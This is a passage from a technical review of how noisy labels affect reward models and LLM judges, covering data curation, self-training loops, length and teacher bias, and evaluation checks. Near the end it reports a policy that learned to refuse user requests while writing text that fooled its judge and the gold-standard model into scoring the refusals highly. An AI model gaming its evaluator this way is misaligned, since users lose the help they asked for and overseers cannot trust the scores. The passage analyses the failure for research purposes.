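These gains are large and consistent, but the judging instructions count every refusal as safe, and the paper has no matching test of helpfulness. A reward model that led the policy to refuse everything would therefore also score well.

### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

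SelectiveRM drops suspect labels instead of correcting them, and it needs no clean set. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the portion of the data where the two fit worst. If 20% of the labels are wrong, it works best when it keeps about 80%. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how noisy the data are, and the obvious way to find out is to check a small sample by hand. Under a different noise simulation from CleanRM's, SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.087 to 0.308, with smaller gains on the other two datasets.

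This approach is weak against systematic noise, as the SelectiveRM paper partly acknowledges. If 60% of the labels on some recognisable group of examples are wrong, the correct 40% disagree with their neighbours, and dropping them would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

A correct label can also look like an error. In a check of public datasets before the paper's experiments, an error-finding program called Cleanlab flagged 4% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. Wu estimated only 10–15% for HH-RLHF. The difference probably comes from the format. Cleanlab checked 321,600 examples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, so each pair had apparently been split into one response labeled "good" and one labeled "bad". A mediocre response is then labeled "good" if its partner was worse, and that label looks like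 an error even though the original comparison may be correct.

A few human checks can make a neighbour-based method safer. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates which of a language-model judge's verdicts a person would overturn. It starts from a small set of human-checked verdicts, uses them to estimate errors in similar comparisons, and selects some of the comparisons that remain uncertain for people to check. On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, it raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human checks. Checking 101 randomly chosen verdicts by hand would correct about 36 of them and add 1.2 percentage points. Four standard classifiers trained on 590 checks all made the verdicts worse.

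The gain was much larger for a weak judge. Agreement for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, although repeated runs differed by nearly 10 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, *AURA* reversed more than 2,200 verdicts when the step that spreads evidence between similar comparisons was switched off, and agreement fell from 63.6% to 53.4%. A bad correction can make noisy labels worse, and a developer would not notice without holding back some clean labels for testing.

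### Growing a large training set from verified pairs

CleanRM and SelectiveRM work with a noisy dataset as given. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, then chose which to keep through a two-stage process that used human labels.

In the first stage, people and language models labelled about a million pairs over eight rounds. The human-verified pairs formed the gold set. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger silver set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and used the gold pairs to pick the best checkpoint.

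The gold pairs also showed where the reward model was weak. If it gave the human-preferred answer in a gold pair a probability $p$ of winning, the team looked for $k$ similar pairs in the unverified pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

A pair that the model got wrong led to eight new pairs, a narrow success at $p = 0.6$ to four, and a confident success at $p = 0.9$ to one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs and their human labels as examples. Each round thus used the clean labels to choose the checkpoint, direct the search and provide examples for the labelling models.

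The second stage involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage checked the tens of millions of remaining pairs. If it agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. If it disagreed, language models chose the label, again with gold pairs as examples. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A second filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

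This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 75.2%.

In experiments with an earlier version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one the team started with. With curated pairs, the score kept rising as the data grew. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

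Many of the discarded labels were useful once reversed, so deleting them wastes some information. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model that also trained on discarded pairs with winner and loser swapped averaged 88.6%. Reversing a set of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, so most of the swapped pairs were originally mislabelled by the standard of these benchmarks. *WorldPM* supports this, since a model trained on its most strongly rejected forum votes scored far below chance.

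Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the first round separately. Letting language models filter the data without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points, and having people do the filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. Most of the value of human labeling came from how carefully people checked, which the term "human-annotated" leaves out. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what to look for in each pair, the score was 72.1, and with the full procedure, including search and other tools, it was 74.2. The training sets came from different pairs, which alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain to 71.4 is doubtful, but the gain to 74.2 is not.

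None of these runs trains on the uncurated pairs first and the gold pairs last. The finding that uncurated data add nothing applies only when a model trains on everything together, and ORCA's poor first stage suggests that such data may still help if the model trains on clean data afterwards. Curation clearly works better than adding raw data, but the paper doesn't test whether it also works better than training on noisy data first and clean data last, which would need far less labelling by language models.

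### Labels for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Human labels are especially expensive here because someone has to check every step. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 such labels, all for mathematics. The usual cheaper method needs only the correct final answer to each problem. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach that answer.

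These labels measure whether a model can still solve the problem, which can differ from whether the step is correct. For example, a solution to the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 100 might begin by counting 34 multiples instead of 33, and the model might then correct the count and reach 1683. If this happens in 10% of continuations and the rule accepts a step when any of eight continuations succeeds, the wrong step is accepted with probability $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$. If a step is right but the model can finish the problem only 20% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.8^8 = 0.17$, and the step is labeled wrong.

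More sampling does not solve the problem. With 32 continuations, the correct step almost never fails, but the wrong one passes 97% of the time. Using the share of successful continuations as the label avoids this, but a hard correct step then scores about as low as an easy wrong one. The errors are systematic because they depend on the problem's difficulty and the ability of the model that writes the continuations.

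In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the Qwen team reported that process reward models trained on labels from continuations performed worse than those trained on labels from a language-model judge or from people. To address this, the team used consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the labels from continuations and from a language-model judge put the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the data.

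As with the two annotators of TRIVIA+, agreement between two sources is the strongest evidence for a label when their errors are independent. Two sources are also unlikely to pick the same wrong step of a ten-step solution by accident. A judge that reads the argument and a count of successful continuations have fairly different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. But both may still miss the same subtle mistake, and the filter probably removes many hard solutions along with the mislabelled ones.

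Process reward models would suit a noisy-to-clean schedule well. A developer could train on millions of noisy labels derived from continuations, then on human step labels like those in PRM800K. The Qwen team compared the label sources as alternatives, so its results do not show whether training on the noisy labels first helps when human labels follow.

### Evaluators that learn from their own agreement

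Some methods use no clean labels and have the evaluator help produce its own training data. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model as a generative judge of answers about images. For questions with short answers, the model answered each question 16 times. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, it was labelled the better answer and a different one was labelled the worse. For descriptions, the model rewrote a text to include deliberate mistakes, for instance changing a modern downtown with buildings of 40 to 50 storeys into a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15.

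The judge then wrote judgements of these pairs. The team kept the judgements where it chose the expected winner in both orders, fine-tuned the judge on them, and repeated the process with the new judge. The table shows accuracy after each round on two benchmarks and on one part of each.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination part | Multimodal RewardBench | Its safety part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
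| Start | 38.3% | 30.4% | 49.9% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 28.9% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 52.9% | 52.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 42.6% | 53.8% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 53.9% | 32.9% |

The judge improved a good deal overall, but unevenly. Accuracy on hallucinations peaked in the second round and then fell by ten points. Accuracy on safety barely changed, presumably because the model never wrote harmful answers to compare. The team used these two benchmarks to decide when to stop, so the final scores are probably somewhat inflated.

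In such a loop, agreement can rise without accuracy. If the model usually makes the same counting mistake, the wrong total becomes the majority answer and is therefore treated as the winner. The judge started as the same model, so it is likely to accept that answer, and the next round trains it on reasoning that supports the mistake. The share of judgements that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43% over the rounds, which would happen whether the judge was becoming more accurate or only reinforcing its own errors. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the reasoning from early and late rounds by hand, without knowing which was which. They found the later reasoning better in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%, but they looked at only 20 examples.

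In one of their experiments, self-agreement seems to have been a better training signal than the truth. The judge did worse on visual questions and reasoning when they chose winners by the datasets' known correct answers instead of by majority vote. The majority-vote version was ahead by about 9% on average, partly because more of the judge's verdicts passed the filter under majority voting. Cutting that set to the same size reduced its lead. The team suspects that a judge can also pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and that training then reinforces those reasons. This would explain why correct labels aren't sufficient, but not why less accurate ones should be better. The experiment needs repeating with a benchmark that wasn't used to decide when to stop training, to check whether the remaining gap is real.

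A loop is safer if something outside the model determines the labels. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, trained judges to notice when a description puts the events of a video in the wrong order. They cut three segments from each video, had the model describe each one, and joined the descriptions in chronological order to form a true claim. Swapping two descriptions gave a false claim about the same events. Both labels come from the order of the segments in the video.

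Some descriptions are vague or would fit another segment equally well, so the current judge also filters the data. It scores every description against every segment and keeps the 60% of examples whose descriptions most distinctly fit their own segments. The team measured the result by AUC, the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one, multiplied by 100. The table gives averages over three test sets for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the first column, the false claims put events in the wrong order, and in the second, they include an event that did not happen.

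| Training | Wrong order | Wrong event |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| One round, true order of events | 79.0 | 92.4 |
| One round, random order labels | 49.7 | 91.6 |
| Two rounds, true order of events | 79.9 | 91.7 |

When the order labels were random, the judge lost all ability to recognise the right order, even though the videos, descriptions and filter were the same. The first round's gain on order therefore came from the timeline, not from the model's agreement with itself. The second round used the improved judge to choose the examples again and retrained from the original model, which added 0.9 points on order and lost 0.7 on events. The gain on order was 2.7 points on a set of short synthetic videos and almost nothing on the other two sets. A better judge could make a cleaner selection, but the second round chose from the same video segments and descriptions, so the model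 had very little new to learn.

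## Errors that survive the clean stage

A clean stage corrects an evaluator only where a clean label contradicts it. Suppose a reward model learned to prefer long answers in the noisy stage. If the longer answer is also the better one in every clean pair, no clean label contradicts this preference, and the model keeps it.

### A length bias with too few counterexamples

A reward model might have only two adjustable numbers, a weight $u$ on quality and a weight $w$ on length. The better answer then outscores the worse one by $u+w$ when it is longer and by $u-w$ when it is shorter. If $u = 0.5$ and $w = 1$ after the noisy stage, these differences are 1.5 and −0.5, so the model misranks every pair in which the better answer is shorter.

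Now train it on clean pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A pair won by the longer answer raises $u$ and $w$ by the same amount, which leaves $u-w$ where it was. Only pairs won by the shorter answer can change it. If they make up a share $f$ of the clean set and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step raises $d = u-w$ by

$$2\eta f\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The table shows the model after 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, each using all 1,000 clean pairs. The last column gives its accuracy on new pairs with the same mix as the clean set.

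| Clean pairs won by the shorter answer | Score difference, longer answer better | Score difference, shorter answer better | Accuracy on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59 | −0.50 | 100% |
| 20 | 2.58 | −0.38 | 98% |
| 200 | 2.45 | 0.48 | 100% |

The first two models perform very well on pairs like those in the clean set, but both are still wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. If the shorter answer is better in half the pairs they evaluate in use, their accuracy is 50%. The score difference takes about 2,200 steps to reach zero with 20 counterexamples, and about 220 steps with 200. Most developers lower the learning rate at the switch to clean labels, which increases both step counts proportionally.

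Ten times as many clean pairs with the same 2% of counterexamples would not speed up the correction, because $f$ would stay the same. They would still help, because a real network has millions of weights and can memorise 20 counterexamples while keeping its preference for length everywhere else, which is harder to do with 200 different ones.

The same mechanism explains why *WorldPM*'s length bias shrank during the noisy stage itself, where many votes went to shorter answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tried to supply the missing cases. Its evaluators preferred the more structured of two responses 89.5% of the time, and across all the biases it studied, they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. Fine-tuning reward models on counterfactual pairs, which separate such features from quality, reduced this disagreement by 6.9% on average. Most of the disagreement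 remained, even though the new data targeted the biases directly.

### Traces of early training

Early evidence from image classification indicates that label noise can still affect a model after later training. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then froze the network and trained only a new output layer on other datasets. When the test images resembled that layer's training images, 5% or 10% noise in the first stage slightly improved accuracy. When the test images differed, such as sketches after training on photographs, any amount of noise reduced accuracy.

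Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's internal features. Noise spread the features over more dimensions, which a new output layer can use on familiar images. It also weakened the dominant component, which seems to carry most of what transfers to unfamiliar images.

*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also tested updating more of the weights, since a frozen network has little chance to recover from noisy pretraining. The gap between noisy and clean pretraining shrank as the share of trainable weights grew. When all weights were trainable, the gap was no longer prominent for ResNet-50 but stayed significant for ViT-B-16, a larger model. An evaluator whose clean stage trains only the scoring layer will probably keep more of its early errors than one whose clean stage trains all the weights.

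Later work on language models found smaller effects, which depend on the kind of noise. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, mixed meaningless tokens into the text used to train GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. Uniformly random tokens raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%, even when they made up 20% of the data. A linear classifier trained on the noisy model's features averaged 71.3% over four text tasks, compared with 71.2% for the model trained without noise.

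The result changed when the meaningless tokens clustered around one part of the vocabulary. This noise was easier to learn than uniform noise and, at 5% of the data, raised the loss on clean text less. Yet the linear classifier's average fell to 69.8%. Replacing it with a small neural network brought the average back to 71.1%, so the features still held the useful information, but in a form that a linear layer could not use. Most reward models compute their score with a linear layer, although training normally updates the rest of the network too.

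*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tests 500 steps of training on artificial sequences before the noisy text, rather than clean data after it. Its main measure is loss on clean text, which did not reveal the damage in Ru and colleagues' experiment. Both studies use corrupted text rather than wrong labels, so neither directly shows what an evaluator retains from wrong labels.

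Reward models provide closer evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

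Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama consistently favoured words about individual achievement, such as "Freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "Love". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the language models they were built on. When the researchers trained their own reward models with varying sources and amounts of preference data, the difference was "surprisingly durable". This shows that a tendency can persist through training, but neither preference is a mistake, so it isn't evidence of harm. The difference likely persists because few preference pairs involve a choice between such words, so almost nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts the original tendency.

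### Judges that favour their teacher

Because language models tend to prefer their own answers, a judge trained on one model's verdicts may learn to prefer that model's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on judgements written by GPT-4.

Training raised accuracy on all six standard benchmarks. But on pairs where one answer came from GPT-4 and the other from a different model, the judge chose GPT-4's answer 75.3% of the time, while people chose it 62.8% of the time. On OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer, the judge picked the better answer only 18.2% of the time, down from 32.2% before any fine-tuning.

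The written reasoning in the training data caused some of the bias, as well as the wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues retrained the judge on only the pairs where GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner. Its accuracy on the flawed answers was 18.0% when trained with GPT-4's reasoning and 23.0% when trained with GPT-3.5's reasoning for the same verdicts. GPT-4's reasoning often praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations, and the judge learned to favor them. Checking verdicts against human labels would therefore leave part of the bias in a generative judge's training data.

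The proposed remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a second model as an assistant. AGDe-Judge first trains a small model on pairs where the teacher and assistant agree, then uses that model's scores to discard pairs without a clear winner. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's reasoning based on them. Finally, the judge trains on the revised data.

| Training data | Accuracy on GPT-4's flawed answers | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
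|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | – |
| GPT-4's judgements | 18.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's judgements, mixed | 19.4% | 71.5% |
| AGDe-Judge, GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 68.7% |
| AGDe-Judge, Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3% | 69.4% |
| People | – | 62.8% |

Rewriting the reasoning alone gave 33.5% on the flawed answers, and filtering the labels alone gave 27.4%. The full method removed about half of the excess preference for GPT-4. Accuracy on the standard benchmarks stayed about the same or improved, except for a small drop on RewardBench.

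Guessing would score 50% on the flawed answers, so even the best judge was wrong more often than not. Accuracy also depended heavily on the filter's threshold, falling to 27.7% with a looser one and 23.9% with a tighter one. A judge trained only on Qwen's judgements already reached 36.0%, though it did worse on most standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not end training with human labels, so we don't know whether a clean stage would do better. If the length example is a guide, that stage would need many pairs in which people preferred another model's answer to GPT-4's.

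### New answers and new questions

An evaluator can also become less accurate even when every label is correct, because the answers it has to judge change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using competition mathematics, where an automatic check supplies the labels. Each pair of answers contained a right one and a wrong one from the same model. The "older" models solved about 25% of the problems and the "newer" ones about 45%.

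The table shows consistent accuracy in percent, which counts a judge as right only if it picks the correct answer whichever order the two answers are shown in. All the questions were absent from training, and the table gives results first on older models' answers and then on newer models' answers. The judges were trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make good judgements more probable than bad ones.

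| Training answers | Llama, 8B | Ministral, 8B | Mistral, 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 / 27.8 | 33.8 / 29.1 | 40.8 / 38.0 |
| Older | 39.4 / 33.9 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 68.6 / 65.4 |
| Newer | 39.6 / 40.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 | 66.3 / 69.7 |
| Older, then newer | 40.1 / 37.2 | 55.3 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 66.1 |

Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but so did the untrained models, so part of the drop came from newer answers being harder to judge. A better measure of ageing is how much a judge gains from up-to-date training, which was between 4 and 7 points on newer answers. Training on newer answers did little harm on older ones, where two of the three judges gained slightly and the third lost at most 2.3 points.

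Continual training, in which a judge already trained on older answers is trained further on newer ones, resembles a noisy-to-clean schedule, except that the answers change between stages rather than the label quality. Singh and colleagues conclude that it adapts to both kinds of answer in a more balanced way, and that for two of the models it nearly removes the advantage of starting afresh on newer answers. The accuracies in the table do not support the second claim, because all three continually trained judges score about 4 points lower on newer answers than the judges that started afresh. The continually trained judges made only one pass over the new data, compared with three for the others, and their training setting held them close to their earlier behaviour. The effects of the old training may have persisted, or the second stage may have been too short.

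Accuracy fell more on new questions than on new answers to the training questions. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on fresh answers to its training questions and 69.7% on questions it had never seen. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the unseen questions were no harder. A developer who tests a judge only on new answers to old questions would overstate its accuracy on new questions by about 9 points.

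### Tests that share the errors

The choice of test labels matters as much as the choice of questions. A judge that shares the labels' bias gets credit for its mistakes, as happened with the model-made labels of TRIVIA+. The source of the test answers can also distort a comparison, even when every label is right.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate both problems in *RankJudge*, a method for generating tests of judges. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one of them, so the instructions determine which conversation is labelled better. A judge must identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place among 21 judges, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 kept almost the same order.

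Planting flaws did not guarantee correct labels. Automatic checks by GPT-5.5 reduced 1,200 generated pairs to 821, and removing the pairs that all judges got right or all got wrong left 703. The team then checked a random sample of 120 by hand and found that 17 (14%) had a wrong or ambiguous label, in some cases because the pair contained a second flaw. The bad labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs, with difficulty estimated by a Bradley-Terry model that treats each judge and each pair as opponents.

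To see whether the hardest pairs also made worse training data, the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of three difficulty bands, using the same number of pairs from each. On the hand-checked clean pairs, the model trained on the hardest fifth scored less than half as well as the one trained on the easiest 60%. Wrong labels could explain this, but a small model may also learn little from very hard pairs even when the labels are correct.

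*RankJudge* now leaves out the hardest 5% of pairs, which is reasonable for a ranking but risky when the aim is to find a shared bias. If nearly all the judges prefer confident answers, a correctly labelled pair in which the confident answer is wrong will look just as hard as a mislabelled one, and deleting it removes the evidence of the bias. Someone has to read the pairs to tell these two cases apart, and if time is short, the hardest pairs are the best ones to read.

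### Policies trained against fine-tuned judges

A judge that does well on a good static test can still fail once a policy trains against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which then served as the gold standard for evaluating the policies. Ordinary judges gave only a score, while reasoning judges, trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first.

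Policies trained against ordinary judges eventually fell in gold-standard score, and a larger judge only delayed the decline. Policies trained against reasoning judges seemed to do far better. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly towards the maximum.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, which was based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and, in every output, wrote text that misled the judge into approving a refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6%, above several frontier models of the time.

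Agreement with the gold standard did not predict these outcomes. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge with written scoring guides had an agreement of 0.897 and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 0.893, yet the policies trained against them had opposite results. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, without imitating the larger model's reasoning, produced the same falling gold-standard scores as ordinary judges. Imitation may have passed a weakness of the larger model on to the small judge, and a policy that learned to exploit it in the small judge could then exploit it in the larger model too. The policy's answers also fooled GPT-4.1, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so this does not show whether other developers' models share the weakness.

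Better labels from the same teacher would not have exposed the trick, because the teacher also rated it as good. CleanRM's policy tests could also have missed a similar trick, because their judge counted every refusal as safe.

### Checks for a surviving error

The first check is to split test accuracy by each feature that might have biased the noisy labels, such as answer length, headings, lists or a confident tone. An evaluator that is right on 90% of test pairs could be right on 97% of the four fifths won by the longer answer and 62% of the rest. The split needs enough pairs of the rarer kind, because an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 11 points with 20 pairs and 2.4 points with 400.

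Accuracy alone isn't enough to show whether an evaluator favors a particular model's answers. A developer should also compare how often the evaluator and people choose each model's answers. The evaluator chose GPT-4's answers 75.3% of the time, which is evidence of bias only because people chose them 62.8% of the time. GPT-4's answers may well deserve to win most comparisons.

Generative judges also need to be tested with the two answers in swapped order. If a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 30%, its ordinary accuracy is 75% but its consistent accuracy is 60%. This test detects only position bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pass, as will a reward model that scores each answer separately.

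Finally, the evaluator needs a clean test set from outside its training sources. The questions should be new, the answers should come from models that contributed nothing to training, and the labels should come from people or an automatic check rather than from the teacher. If the evaluator will supply rewards, the set should also include answers from late in the training of a policy trained against it, since the misleading answers in the reasoning-judge experiment became common only after several hundred steps. People have to read some of these answers because a stronger judge may also rate misleading ones highly.
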